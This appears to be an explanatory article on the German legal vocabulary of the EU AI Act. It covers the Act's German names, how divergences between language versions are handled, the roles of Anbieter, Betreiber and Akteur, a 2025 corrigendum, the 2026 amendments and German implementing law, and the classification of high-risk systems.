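# KI-Verordnung: the German vocabulary of the EU AI Act

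## The German name and the legal standing of the German text

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament and the Council, in which the member governments sit, adopted it on 13 June 2024. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. The Act bans a short list of practices, sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and requires disclosure for chatbots and deepfakes. Makers of general-purpose models have separate duties. The Act applies directly in every member state, and courts, authorities and companies in Germany and Austria work with the German text.

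### What German speakers call it

The official German short title is *Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, "Regulation on artificial intelligence". It appears in brackets at the end of the long full title, both in the European Parliament and Council's *Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2024), the German text of May 2024, and in the Official Journal, the gazette in which EU laws are published. The English version has "Artificial Intelligence Act" in the same place. German speakers shorten the name to *KI-Verordnung*, KI being *künstliche Intelligenz*, and lawyers shorten it further to *KI-VO*. Neither short form is part of the official title, but the German government added "KI-Verordnung" after the official name in the bill for applying the Act in Germany, the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*.

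Older articles often use *KI-VO-E*, where the E stands for *Entwurf*, "draft". *Verordnung der EU über Künstliche Intelligenz (KI-VO)* (Ukrow, 2025), a legal commentary from the media authority of Rhineland-Palatinate, lists several articles from 2021 to 2023 with this abbreviation in their titles. The E matters because an article on "Art. 3 Nr. 1 KI-VO-E" discusses a definition of AI that the legislators later replaced.

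"AI Act" is also common inside German sentences, where it takes German endings. Bitkom's *Ab Sonntag greifen weitere Regeln des AI Acts* (2026), a press release from the digital industry's association, uses the English name throughout. The KI Bundesverband's *Policy Prompt AI Act* (2026), from an association of AI companies, uses the compound *AI-Act-Durchführungsgesetz* ("AI Act implementing statute") and, a few lines later, a new coordination centre's nickname, *KoKIVO*, which contains the German abbreviation. Authorities seem to prefer the German name. When the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), Germany's Federal Network Agency, announced its new role, it used *KI-Verordnung* in its German headline and "AI Act" in its English one. These are only a handful of texts, and the distinction is not strict. *KI-VO*, Andrae and Pohle's commentary for practitioners, introduces the law under both names.

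A fourth name, *KI-Gesetz*, appears on the European Commission's German web pages. It goes back to the Commission's proposal of April 2021, COM(2021) 206, whose German short title was *Gesetz über künstliche Intelligenz*. Taylor Wessing's *Konsolidierte Fassung der KI-Verordnung (EP-Vorschlag)* (2023) reproduces the official title, with *Gesetz*, below the law firm's own heading, which uses *KI-Verordnung*. The final text dropped *Gesetz*, whereas the Digital Services Act of 2022 is still called the *Gesetz über digitale Dienste*.

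*Gesetz* is the literal counterpart of "act", but in German domestic law a *Gesetz* ranks above a *Verordnung*. A *Gesetz* is a statute passed by parliament. A *Verordnung*, in full *Rechtsverordnung*, is a rule that the executive makes under a power granted by statute, and Article 80 of the German constitution requires that statute to specify the content, purpose and extent of the power. The *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the implementing statute published in the Bundesgesetzblatt (Federal Law Gazette), uses both terms. It opens with the formula that the Bundestag has passed the following *Gesetz*, and its section on test environments for AI empowers the federal digital ministry to lay down details by *Rechtsverordnung* or to delegate that power to the Bundesnetzagentur.

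The KI-Verordnung is a regulation in the sense of Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union: it has general application, is binding in its entirety and applies directly in every member state, without a national statute to transpose it. A German reader who thinks only of domestic law could mistake it for a minor executive rule. It takes precedence over conflicting national law, so the German *Gesetz* that implements it is subordinate to the *Verordnung*. *Abstimmung über die Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Hausding, 2026), published on the German parliament's website, blurs the two by announcing a vote "on the Regulation" when the Bundestag had before it the bill to implement it.

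### One law in 24 languages

All language versions of an EU law are equally authentic, so none is legally the original. Regulation No 1 of 1958 requires the institutions to draft regulations in all the official languages, of which there are now 24. The Official Journal entry for the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, lists all 24.

The act was drafted largely in English, and the cover page of the German text of May 2024 is marked "(OR. en)", for an English original. The English drafting probably explains why some of the German is stiff, but it does not give the English text a higher legal rank. A court may not resolve a doubt about the German text by treating the English text as the only authoritative one.

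Where language versions diverge, the Court of Justice of the European Union compares them and looks for the reading that fits the purpose and general scheme of the rules. A leading case, *Stauder v City of Ulm* (Case 29/69, 1969), came from Germany. The Commission had allowed member states to supply cheap butter to people on welfare. The German text required a voucher with the recipient's name on it, while other versions required only a voucher that referred to the person concerned. Erich Stauder objected to revealing his name to shopkeepers. The Court held that one version could not be read in isolation and had to be interpreted according to the intention and aim behind the rules, in the light of all four languages of the time. It chose the more liberal reading over the literal German wording because the liberal reading was enough to achieve the aim.

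The German and English texts of the AI Act also diverge, for example in Article 3(40), which defines a biometric categorisation system as one that sorts people into groups by their biometric data. The English definition covers such a system "unless it is ancillary to another commercial service" and strictly necessary for technical reasons. The German wording that Ukrow reprinted in September 2025 has *sofern* ("provided that") instead of "unless", which turns the exception into a condition. The English sense should prevail under the Court's approach, because recital 16, one of the numbered reasons that precede the articles, excludes such ancillary features from the concept of biometric categorisation.

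The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI* (2026), contains a newer mistake. In English, one sentence of its recital 12 begins "As concerns deployers", meaning those who use an AI system. The German has "In Bezug auf Anbieter" ("as concerns providers"), but the same sentence later refers to the *Betreiber*, the deployer, so a careful reader can spot the mistake without the English text.

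The EU corrects such mistakes with a *Berichtigung* (corrigendum), a notice in the Official Journal that quotes the faulty passage and gives the correct one after the words *muss es heißen* ("should read"). It is meant to fix an error in the published text without changing the policy, so lawyers generally treat the corrected wording as applying from the original date. A Berichtigung may concern only one language. On 9 October 2025 the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) published a German one for the AI Act, number 2025/90802, which corrected a transitional rule for older high-risk systems, among other passages. The Spanish notice of the same date and number in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) replaced the Spanish word for "deepfake", *ultrasuplantación*, with *ultrafalsificación*.

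Sometimes the EU adopts a new legal act instead. The European Commission did this with a banking regulation, Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/857, after it found errors in 18 language versions, including the German one.

### KI-System and KI-Modell

Nearly everything in the Act depends on whether a product is a *KI-System* (AI system), a term defined in point 1 of Article 3. The table shows the German and English wordings from the Official Journal side by side. The German is taken from Ukrow's reprint and the English from Springlex's online copy, *Article 3 Definitions* (2024).

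| German | English |
|---|---|
| "ein maschinengestütztes System" | "a machine-based system" |
| "für einen in unterschiedlichem Grade autonomen Betrieb ausgelegt" | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
| "nach seiner Betriebsaufnahme anpassungsfähig sein kann" | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" |
| "für explizite oder implizite Ziele" | "for explicit or implicit objectives" |
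| "aus den erhaltenen Eingaben", with the verb "ableitet" | "infers, from the input it receives" |
| "wie Ausgaben", with the verb "erstellt werden" | "how to generate outputs" |
| "Vorhersagen, Inhalte, Empfehlungen oder Entscheidungen", as examples | "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions", as examples |
| "die physische oder virtuelle Umgebungen beeinflussen können" | "that can influence physical or virtual environments" |

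The German and English definitions of an AI system match closely. In both, autonomy is a matter of degree and adaptiveness is optional ("kann", "may"), so a system that never changes after launch can still qualify.

The definition of an AI system depends mainly on *ableiten*, the German for "infer". Literally it means "to derive", and in logic and mathematics an *Ableitung* is a strict derivation, but the Act uses the word more loosely. According to recital 12, the ability to *ableiten* is an essential feature of AI systems. It includes producing outputs as well as deriving models or algorithms from data, by machine learning or by methods that work from coded knowledge. Software that only executes rules written entirely by people falls outside the definition. Ukrow's commentary gives about seven pages to this element and no more than about two to any other. *„KI-Systeme“ i.S.d. KI-Verordnung*,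 an article from the law firm CMS, explains that the definition is difficult because the legislators wanted it to be open enough for future technology, and this openness reduces legal certainty.

In two places, the German text uses different words where the English repeats the same one. The definition has *maschinengestützt* ("machine-supported"), but recital 12 explains the word *maschinenbasiert* ("machine-based"). For "deployment", the definition has *Betriebsaufnahme* ("start of operation"), while the recital has *Inbetriebnahme*, a defined term with its own meaning. Neither difference is likely to change a legal result, but a reader who searches the German text for one word will miss the other.

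A *KI-Modell* (AI model) is the component that training produces. It becomes part of a *KI-System* (AI system) once someone adds what it needs for use, such as an interface. The Act defines "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model" alone. The distinction between models and systems has practical effects. For example, the German implementing statute applies to *KI-Systeme* under its first section.

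### Supporting terms

Much of the remaining vocabulary comes from EU product-safety law, and a literal reading of the German can mislead.

| German term | Literal meaning | English in the Act | What to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverkehrbringen | bringing into circulation | placing on the market | The first supply of a system or general-purpose model on the EU market |
| Bereitstellung auf dem Markt | provision on the market | making available on the market | Any commercial supply, paid or free |
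| Inbetriebnahme | taking into operation | putting into service | Supply of a system for first use, or the provider's own use |
| Zweckbestimmung | determination of purpose | intended purpose | The provider sets it, in manuals and also in advertising |
| Fehlanwendung | wrong application | misuse | Counts where it is reasonably foreseeable |
| Konformitätsbewertung | conformity evaluation | conformity assessment | The check on whether a high-risk system meets the requirements |
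| KI-Kompetenz | AI competence | AI literacy | Skills and knowledge, including awareness of risks |
| KI-Reallabor | AI real-world laboratory | AI regulatory sandbox | A controlled setting under an authority's supervision |
| Büro für Künstliche Intelligenz | bureau for artificial intelligence | AI Office | Legally a function of the Commission |
| KI-Gremium | AI committee | AI Board | Short for *Europäisches Gremium für Künstliche Intelligenz* |
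| menschliche Aufsicht | human supervision | human oversight | People watching over a system in use |

*Inbetriebnahme* ("putting into service") applies only to systems, so a company can place a model on the market but cannot, in the Act's terms, put one into service.

Some of the German terms are easy to confuse. *Gremium* alone means the Board, but the *wissenschaftliches Gremium* is a different body, the scientific panel of independent experts. *Aufsicht* means both human oversight of a machine and an authority's supervision of companies. A *KI-Reallabor* is not the same as a *Test unter Realbedingungen* (a test in real-world conditions), which may take place inside or outside a Reallabor.

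### Reading a German citation

A typical reference is "Art. 6 Abs. 2 KI-VO i. V. m. Anhang III". *Art.* stands for *Artikel*, *Abs.* for *Absatz* (a numbered paragraph), and *Anhang* means "annex". The abbreviation *i. V. m.* stands for *in Verbindung mit*, "in conjunction with", and marks two provisions that work only together. In English style, the reference is "Article 6(2) of the AI Act in conjunction with Annex III". Under Article 6(2), as published in the Official Journal, the AI systems in Annex III count as high-risk (European Parliament and Council, 2024), so the citation refers to this basis for high-risk classification. The same reference appears in full in the implementing statute, with "Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689" in place of KI-VO.

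German lawyers cite legal texts more precisely than English ones, down to the single sentence (*Satz*). *UAbs.* means a subparagraph, *Buchst.* or *lit.* a lettered point, *Nr.* a numbered point and *EG* a recital (*Erwägungsgrund*). The definitions in Article 3 are numbered points, so the exact form is "Art. 3 Nr. 1", although CMS writes "Art. 3 Abs. 1". The sign §, which Germans read aloud as *Paragraf*, marks a section of a German statute rather than a paragraph. EU regulations do not use it for their articles.

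*ABl.* stands for *Amtsblatt*, the Official Journal. A full citation includes corrections. For example, the implementing statute cites the AI Act as "ABl. L, 2024/1689, 12.7.2024; 2025/90802, 9.10.2025", where 2025/90802 is the correction (*Berichtigung*).

### The law in December 2026

The AI Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, amends the KI-VO. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* (2026). Its German short title is *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI*. It postpones the main high-risk rules and prohibits AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. Companies previously had to ensure their staff's AI literacy (*KI-Kompetenz*) and now have to support it. Anyone quoting the KI-VO needs to check whether their copy includes these amendments.

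The KI-MIG took effect two days later, on 29 July. The name is short for *KI-Marktüberwachungs-und-Innovationsförderungs-Gesetz*, roughly "AI Market Surveillance and Innovation Promotion Act". Strictly, it is Article 1 of a wider implementing statute that also amends three other German laws. The looser name *Durchführungsgesetz* ("implementing statute") is also common, and appears in *KI-MIG*, a press release from the TÜV-Verband, the association of technical inspection bodies.

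The KI-MIG makes the Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates energy, telecoms, post and rail networks, the central German authority for the AI Act. It is the market surveillance authority wherever the statute names no other, which Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* calls "residual competence". It is also the single point of contact for other European authorities and the public, and the central office for complaints (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). It houses the coordination centre, nicknamed KoKIVO, and an independent three-member chamber that supervises high-risk systems in policing, migration and justice.

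The financial regulator BaFin supervises AI in the financial business of the firms it already oversees. The established product-safety authorities remain responsible for the products they already cover, and the federal states supervise their own public bodies and the media.

The KI-MIG's own list of fines, of up to €50,000, covers breaches of the AI Act "in der Fassung vom 13. Juni 2024" (the version of 13 June 2024). Those fines therefore apply to breaches of the original Act, although the AI Omnibus had amended it two days before the KI-MIG took effect.

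## Anbieter, Betreiber, Akteur: provider, deployer, operator

The KI-VO assigns duties by role. A company that sells CV-screening software has different obligations from a bank that buys it, and a firm that mistakes its role may prepare for the wrong obligations. Points 3, 4 and 8 of Article 3 define the three main roles. The table gives the core of each definition from the Official Journal, with the German as Ukrow reprints it.

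| Role | German | English |
|---|---|---|
| *Anbieter*, provider | develops a system or model, or has it developed, and markets it "unter ihrem eigenen Namen oder ihrer Handelsmarke" | the same, "under its own name or trademark" |
| *Betreiber*, deployer | uses an AI system "in eigener Verantwortung" | uses an AI system "under its authority" |
| Exception for the Betreiber | "im Rahmen einer persönlichen und nicht beruflichen Tätigkeit" | "in the course of a personal non-professional activity" |
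| *Akteur*, operator | "Anbieter, Produkthersteller, Betreiber, Bevollmächtigten, Einführer oder Händler" | "provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor" |

The definitions of *Anbieter* and provider match. A company that commissions an AI system and supplies it under its own brand is the *Anbieter*, even if it writes no code and charges nothing. The everyday meaning of *Anbieter*, anyone who offers something for sale, can mislead. Under the Act, a dealer who resells another company's system is a *Händler* (distributor), while a firm that builds a tool only for its own staff can be an *Anbieter* because it puts the system into service under its own name. The term also covers makers of general-purpose models.

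*Akteur* is the umbrella term, so a rule for Akteure applies to both providers and deployers. EU product law also uses the word, calling an "economic operator" a *Wirtschaftsakteur*. In ordinary German it means any participant, but the Act uses it more narrowly, so job applicants whose CVs go through a screening system are not Akteure.

### "Under its authority" and "in eigener Verantwortung"

The definitions of Betreiber and deployer differ in one phrase. The English "under its authority" suggests a power to decide, while the German *in eigener Verantwortung* ("on its own responsibility") suggests answering for the result. In a company, the person who decides and the person who answers for the result can be different. A recruiter who runs applications through the employer's software did not decide to buy it, but may well work *eigenverantwortlich*, a word German job advertisements use for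 people who work without close supervision. On a literal reading of the German, the recruiter could be a Betreiber.

That reading is almost certainly wrong. The German version of recital 13, which Ukrow also reprints, translates the same English phrase more closely as "unter ihrer Befugnis" ("under its power"). The German version of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, also translates "authority" as *Verantwortung* in its definition of a third party. The translators of the KI-VO were probably following that habit rather than setting a different test.

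The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices describe authority over a system as responsibility for deciding to deploy it and for how it is used. Employees who act under a company's procedures and control are not deployers themselves.

German lawyers generally treat the employer as the Betreiber too, since employees work on its instructions. *KI-Agenten und KI-Verordnung*, a November 2026 article on the German legal blog Digitalisierung & Recht, assigns the business roles to companies and mentions employees only as people whose AI literacy the company must support. The Act's structure fits this reading. Article 4 distinguishes providers and deployers from their staff, and Article 26(7) requires "deployers who are employers" to inform workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace.

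A harder case is an employee who uses a private chatbot account for work without the employer's permission. The exception for personal activity does not apply, because the use is professional. The German phrase makes it somewhat easier to argue that the employee is the Betreiber. That argument is weaker if the employer knew about the practice and tolerated it.

### From Nutzer to Betreiber

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 called this role "user" in English and *Nutzer* in German. The definition of *Nutzer* already contained *in eigener Verantwortung*, so the phrase is older than the choice of *Betreiber*.

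Yesiltuna's (2026) blog post for the Vrije Universiteit Brussel on translating "deployer" into Turkish traces the English term through the negotiations. The Council kept "user" but defined it as the person or body "under whose authority the system is used", which would have settled the question about employees more clearly than the final text does. The European Parliament kept the Commission's definition but replaced "user" with "deployer", the term used in the final text.

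One justification in the legislative record for "deployer" was that the AI community already used the term, and that "user" would conflict with other laws such as the GDPR. Yesiltuna calls this accurate but incomplete. The GDPR does not define "user" and contains the word only three times, always in recitals. Conflict with product law is a better explanation, because the medical device rules refer to a "user", the Machinery Regulation to a "professional user" and the Market Surveillance Regulation to an "end user". "User" was also ambiguous. Parliament's health committee pointed out that doctors and patients have very different relationships to a medical AI system, and proposed a separate definition of "end recipients".

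*Betreiber* avoids the ambiguity of *Nutzer* but can mislead in other ways. In German technical law, a Betreiber runs an installation, such as a plant (*Anlagenbetreiber*) or a power or telecoms network (*Netzbetreiber*). The Betreiber of a website is whoever runs it. Most German speakers would therefore call OpenAI the Betreiber of ChatGPT, but under the KI-VO OpenAI is its Anbieter. A tax adviser who uses ChatGPT for letters to clients is a Betreiber under the KI-VO, although she runs no servers and may not think the word describes her.

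*Betreiber* is also easy to mistranslate, because dictionaries give "operator" for it, while in the Act "operator" means *Akteur*. If a translator renders *Pflichten des Betreibers* ("duties of the deployer") as "duties of the operator", the English seems to include providers and importers. Conversely, translating "operator" as *Betreiber* can limit a rule for all operators to deployers in the German text, as has happened in the Official Journal.

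Other languages found different solutions, which Yesiltuna compares:

- French adapts the English word as *déployeur*.
- Italian borrows "deployer" unchanged.
- Spanish has *responsable del despliegue*, "the one responsible for deployment".
- Dutch first had *exploitant*, which also means "operator", but the final text has *gebruiksverantwoordelijke*, "the one responsible for use". Its model is the Dutch word for a data controller under the GDPR.

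The Dutch legislators thus moved away from the kind of word that German kept. The Spanish and Dutch terms also include responsibility in the name of the role, whereas the German text includes it only in the definition.

### The correction of October 2025

Article 111(2) is a transitional rule for high-risk systems already on the market. Under its original English version, the Act applied to "operators" of systems from before 2 August 2026 only if the design changed significantly after that date. The German text of July 2024 used *Betreiber* (deployers) for "operators", so read literally, the rule protected deployers but not providers.

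*Berichtigung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689*, the German corrigendum of 9 October 2025, replaced "Betreiber von" with "Akteure in Bezug auf" ("operators in relation to"). It made this change twice in recital 177. That recital covers AI components of the EU's large-scale IT systems, which must comply by the end of 2030, and high-risk systems for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030.

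For example, a software company might have first sold a CV-screening system in 2025 and not redesigned it since. The company is the Anbieter, and an employer that uses the system is a Betreiber.

| German text of Article 111(2) | Who benefits | Is the software company covered? | Cut-off for a CV-screening system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, July 2024 | *Betreiber* | No, on a literal reading | 2 August 2026 |
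| Corrected, October 2025 | *Akteure in Bezug auf* | Yes | 2 August 2026 |
| After the AI Omnibus, July 2026 | *Akteure von* | Yes | 2 December 2027 |

Under the original German text, the employer could have kept using the system without new duties, while the software company would have had to meet all provider requirements by August 2026. The correction brought both under the transitional rule. Since a Berichtigung generally applies from the start, the company was probably covered all along, and a court that compared the language versions would likely have agreed. Still, a company that read only the German might have paid for a conformity assessment it did not yet need.

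The AI Omnibus has since rewritten the paragraph. Its German text, the European Union's *Verordnung (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), keeps *Akteure* but drops "in Bezug auf". The resulting phrase, "Akteure von Hochrisiko-KI-Systemen" (roughly "actors of high-risk AI systems"), sounds odd in German, but the meaning is the same. The cut-off is now the date when the high-risk rules begin to apply, which for CV screening is 2 December 2027.

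According to Recital 39, a company that lawfully sold even one unit before the cut-off may continue to sell the same type and model as long as the design stays the same. After a significant design change, the provider must comply in full. Providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. The German text correctly uses *Anbieter und Betreiber* for "providers and deployers" here.

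### The confusion continues

The German AI Omnibus uses the right word in Article 111(2) but the wrong one in at least three other places.

Recital 12, on the new ban on AI-generated child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, wrongly uses *Anbieter* for "deployers". This looks like a copying mistake, since an earlier passage about providers begins with the same words. It should have no legal effect, because the rule itself, Article 5(1a), uses the right word, *Betreiber*. The article prohibits the use of such a system only if the *Betreiber* uses it for the purpose of producing the banned material.

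Recital 36 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) repeats the mistake that the Berichtigung had corrected. It concerns authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies. The last sentence of the English text lets them keep any power they have to request information directly "from operators". The German text has "bei den Betreibern", which leaves out providers. The effect is again limited, since the sentence only preserves powers that exist under other laws.

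The third error is more serious because it is in an operative rule. Article 75a(4) lets officials of the AI Office, the Commission's AI enforcement body, inspect companies on site. The English text allows them to enter the premises "of the operator concerned", but the German text has "des betreffenden Betreibers", which means "of the deployer concerned". But the AI Office's exclusive powers over AI systems mainly cover providers, and extend to deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the same undertaking.

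A provider could therefore argue that the German text gives inspectors no right to enter its offices. The argument would probably fail, because the same paragraph requires the AI Office to notify the "Anbieter" concerned of the inspection, which makes little sense if only deployers can be inspected. The other language versions also count. Still, companies have good reason to examine the exact wording of a power to search their premises, and a further Berichtigung would remove the doubt.

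A different mix-up appears in the European Commission's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (December 2023), a German set of questions and answers. Its two examples of companies under the Act are the developer of a CV-screening program and a bank that buys the program. The German text calls the bank an *Entwickler* (developer) of high-risk AI systems, while the English version, *Artificial Intelligence*, calls it a deployer. Someone probably misread "deployers" as "developers". Further down, the German text uses *Betreiber* correctly.

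The English FAQ of RTR, the Austrian broadcasting and telecoms regulator, contains a similar error. It describes the companies covered by the Act as ranging from "pure providers" of AI tools to "developers of high-risk AI systems". This leaves out deployers, although far more companies use AI systems than develop them.

### What depends on the role

For high-risk systems, most of the work falls on the Anbieter, who has to take the system through a conformity assessment and set up risk and quality management. The Betreiber's duties are in Article 26 and concern the use of the system. A bank that buys a CV-screening program has to:

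- use it according to the provider's instructions;
- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
- make sure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as the bank controls it;
- monitor the system and report risks and serious incidents;
- keep the automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months;
- inform affected workers and their representatives before using the system at the workplace, and tell applicants that it is using the system to make or assist decisions about them.

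These duties apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III, which include CV screening. Some deployers must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. Article 27 requires this of public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems. A private bank would normally need such an assessment for its credit scoring but not for its recruitment software.

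The duty on *KI-Kompetenz* (AI literacy) in Article 4 is much broader, because it applies to providers and deployers of any AI system, whatever its risk. Importers and distributors are Akteure too, but Article 4 does not cover them in those roles. The Act's definition of KI-Kompetenz also covers people affected by AI, but the duty extends only to staff and others who work with AI systems on the company's behalf.

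Companies originally had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy "to their best extent". The AI Omnibus softened this duty, and a new sentence states that they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. Recital 8 of the AI Omnibus justifies the change by the burden on companies, especially smaller ones, and calls the old obligation "stringent", which seems a little strong for a duty that required only best efforts.

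A company must still take measures, and in doing so it must consider its employees' knowledge and experience, the context of use and the people on whom it uses the system. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and the KI-Gremium (AI Board) must adopt recommendations to help the Commission and the member states promote AI literacy.

### Roles for AI agents

AI agents are systems that plan steps, use tools and act in other software. The KI-VO does not define them. Digitalisierung & Recht treats an agent as a KI-System, usually built on a general-purpose model, and reports that the Commission provisionally takes the same view.

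The article's opening example is Grok Bot from the AI company xAI, which since 4 November 2026 has been able to make phone calls for users in the United States. xAI's terms of use make the user the "caller of record" and solely responsible. In the EU, the role depends on the Act's definitions, which lead Digitalisierung & Recht to four typical cases:

| Situation | Role |
|---|---|
| A company buys a finished agent as a service and uses it | Usually only Betreiber |
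| A company builds an agent on another firm's model and offers it to customers under its own name | Anbieter of the agent |
| A company builds an agent under its own name for internal use | Anbieter and Betreiber |
| A private person uses an agent for personal calls | Not a Betreiber; the duties stay with the Anbieter |

The third case may surprise companies that think of an Anbieter as a seller. It follows from the definition of *Inbetriebnahme* (putting into service), which includes a provider's own use. It is less clear what counts as "its own name" for a tool that no outsider sees, and the article does not discuss this.

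The fourth case is narrow. According to Digitalisierung & Recht, the exception no longer applies once someone uses an agent for a *Verein*, a club or association. The wording supports this, since the activity must be both personal and non-professional. A volunteer's call to members on behalf of a sports club is non-professional but not purely personal.

A company's role can also change with how it uses an agent. Under Article 25(1)(c), anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider. A bank that buys an agent made for screening applicants is a Betreiber. If it instead uses a general office agent to sort and rate applications, it can become the Anbieter of a high-risk system, with all the provider duties of Article 16. The original provider is then no longer the Anbieter for that use.

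## Hochrisiko-KI-Systeme: high-risk AI systems

The heaviest duties of *Anbieter* and *Betreiber* apply only if a system is a *Hochrisiko-KI-System*, a high-risk AI system. The compound combines *hoch* ("high"), *Risiko* ("risk") and *KI-System*, matching the English term part by part.

English can also say that a system "is high-risk". Formal German can't use *Hochrisiko* this way, because it works only as the first part of a compound, so the law uses the adjective *hochriskant*. For example, the dates in the new Article 113 concern systems "als hochriskant eingestuft" ("classified as high-risk"). This wording comes from the European Union's *Verordnung (EU) 2026/1744 des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates* (2026), the German text of the AI Omnibus.

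In everyday German, *hochriskant* is stronger than *Hochrisiko-*. A *hochriskante Geldanlage* is an investment that could easily lose everything. *Hochrisiko-* more often marks an official category, as in *Hochrisikospiel*, a football match for which the police expect violence and plan extra officers. A third variant, *KI-Systeme mit hohem Risiko* ("AI systems with a high risk"), is common in explanatory texts and refers to the same class, but sounds more like a measurement.

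### A legal class, not a measured danger

Article 3(2) of the Act defines *Risiko* (risk) as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and the German and English wordings agree. However, whether a system is high-risk depends on lists of products and uses, so a provider does not normally calculate probability or severity to classify it.

A simple program that ranks job applicants for a small firm is therefore high-risk. A general chatbot that gives bad medical advice may harm far more people, but it is usually not high-risk because its provider does not intend it for medical use.

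The legislators considered risk when they compiled the lists, and the Commission has to consider it when it changes Annex III. Ukrow points out that one factor is whether a system processes especially sensitive data, such as health data. For the individual provider, the actual level of risk matters mainly under the exception in Article 6(3).

### The two routes and the exception

**Art. 6 Abs. 1 i. V. m. Anhang I** concerns products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. The provision applies if the AI system is a *Sicherheitsbauteil* (safety component) of such a product, or is itself such a product, and the product requires a *Konformitätsbewertung durch Dritte* (third-party conformity assessment).

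The AI Omnibus narrows this second condition. A third-party assessment no longer counts if it is required only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. Recital 20 adds that a manufacturer may still rely on harmonised standards instead of an outside body where product law offers that choice.

Annex I has two parts. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A, whereas products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, remain mostly under their own sector's rules.

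**Art. 6 Abs. 2 i. V. m. Anhang III** classifies AI systems as high-risk according to their use. Annex III covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, policing, migration, and justice and democratic processes. It lists particular uses within each area, so not every program in a school or personnel department is high-risk. Classification depends on the *Zweckbestimmung*, the provider's intended purpose. According to recital 43 of the AI Omnibus, only the biometric systems in Annex III currently involve outside assessment bodies. Providers of other Annex III systems assess their own.

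Some systems meet the conditions of both routes. Their providers follow the assessment procedure of the relevant product law in Section A.

**Art. 6 Abs. 3** is an exception for Annex III only. A system escapes the class if it poses "kein erhebliches Risiko" ("no significant risk") to health, safety or fundamental rights, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The Act names four situations in which this can be so:

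- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects decision patterns or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- It only prepares an assessment.

The exception never applies to a system that profiles people. A provider who relies on it must document the reasoning before selling the system and register the system in an EU database.

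### An example: two programs for marking schoolwork

Suppose a publisher sells two programs to schools. One reads pupils' essays and proposes grades. The other compares grades a teacher has already given with their earlier grading and flags any that look unusually strict or lenient.

The grading program is high-risk because it is intended to evaluate learning outcomes, a purpose listed in Annex III. The publisher would probably fail if it argued that the program only prepares the teacher's decision. The proposed grade is already an assessment, and a teacher with thirty essays to mark may accept most of the proposals. From 2 December 2027, the publisher will need a conformity assessment and the school will have to assign someone competent to oversee the program.

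The checking program can qualify for the exception. It also relates to how a school evaluates pupils, but it runs only after the teacher has finished grading, and the teacher decides whether to change a grade. Recital 53 of the KI-VO gives almost exactly this example. If the program corrected grades automatically, the exception would no longer apply.

The publisher must still register the checking program. The AI Omnibus shortened the form, so the publisher no longer has to enter a summary of its reasons or a list of the countries where it sells the program. The publisher keeps the full reasoning in its files, and national authorities can ask for it.

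The ban on *Profiling* makes even this example less certain. The KI-VO takes its definition from the GDPR, where profiling includes the automated analysis of a person's performance at work. A program that analyses how one teacher grades comes close to that. Recital 53 suggests that the legislators did not see it as profiling, but a recital cannot override an article.

The classification also depends on the program's purpose. If the publisher advertises the same program as a way for head teachers to appraise their staff, it falls under the employment part of Annex III. If a school decides on its own to use the program this way, the school may itself become the Anbieter of a high-risk system under the rule on changes of purpose.

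### The four-level risk scale

German commentary often presents the Act as a scale or pyramid with four levels of risk. The Commission used such a pyramid to explain its proposal in 2021. The four labels are useful for teaching, but only "high risk" corresponds to a class with "risk" in its legal name.

| Usual German label | English | What the Act contains | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| *unannehmbares Risiko* | unacceptable risk | Prohibited practices, Article 5 | Social scoring |
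| *hohes Risiko* | high risk | *Hochrisiko-KI-Systeme*, Article 6 | CV screening |
| *begrenztes Risiko* | limited risk | Transparency duties for certain systems, Article 50 | Customer-service chatbot |
| *minimales Risiko* | minimal risk | No separate category | Spam filter |

A system can fall under more than one level of the scale. A chatbot that interviews job applicants, for example, can be high-risk and also have to disclose that it is a machine. Emotion recognition falls under three levels: the Act bans it in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, treats it as high-risk in other settings, and requires deployers to inform the people exposed to it.

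The lowest label can also lead a company to think it has no duties, although the AI literacy rule covers even spam filters. General-purpose models do not fit on the scale either, because *systemisches Risiko* (systemic risk) is a separate class for models.

### Sicherheitsbauteil: safety component

Whether an AI system in a lift or a toy is high-risk often depends on the word *Sicherheitsbauteil*. The AI Omnibus kept the 2024 definition in Article 3(14) and added a clause on what a safety function is. The table gives the core of the Official Journal wording. The 2024 text is from copies by Ukrow and Springlex, and the English addition is from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

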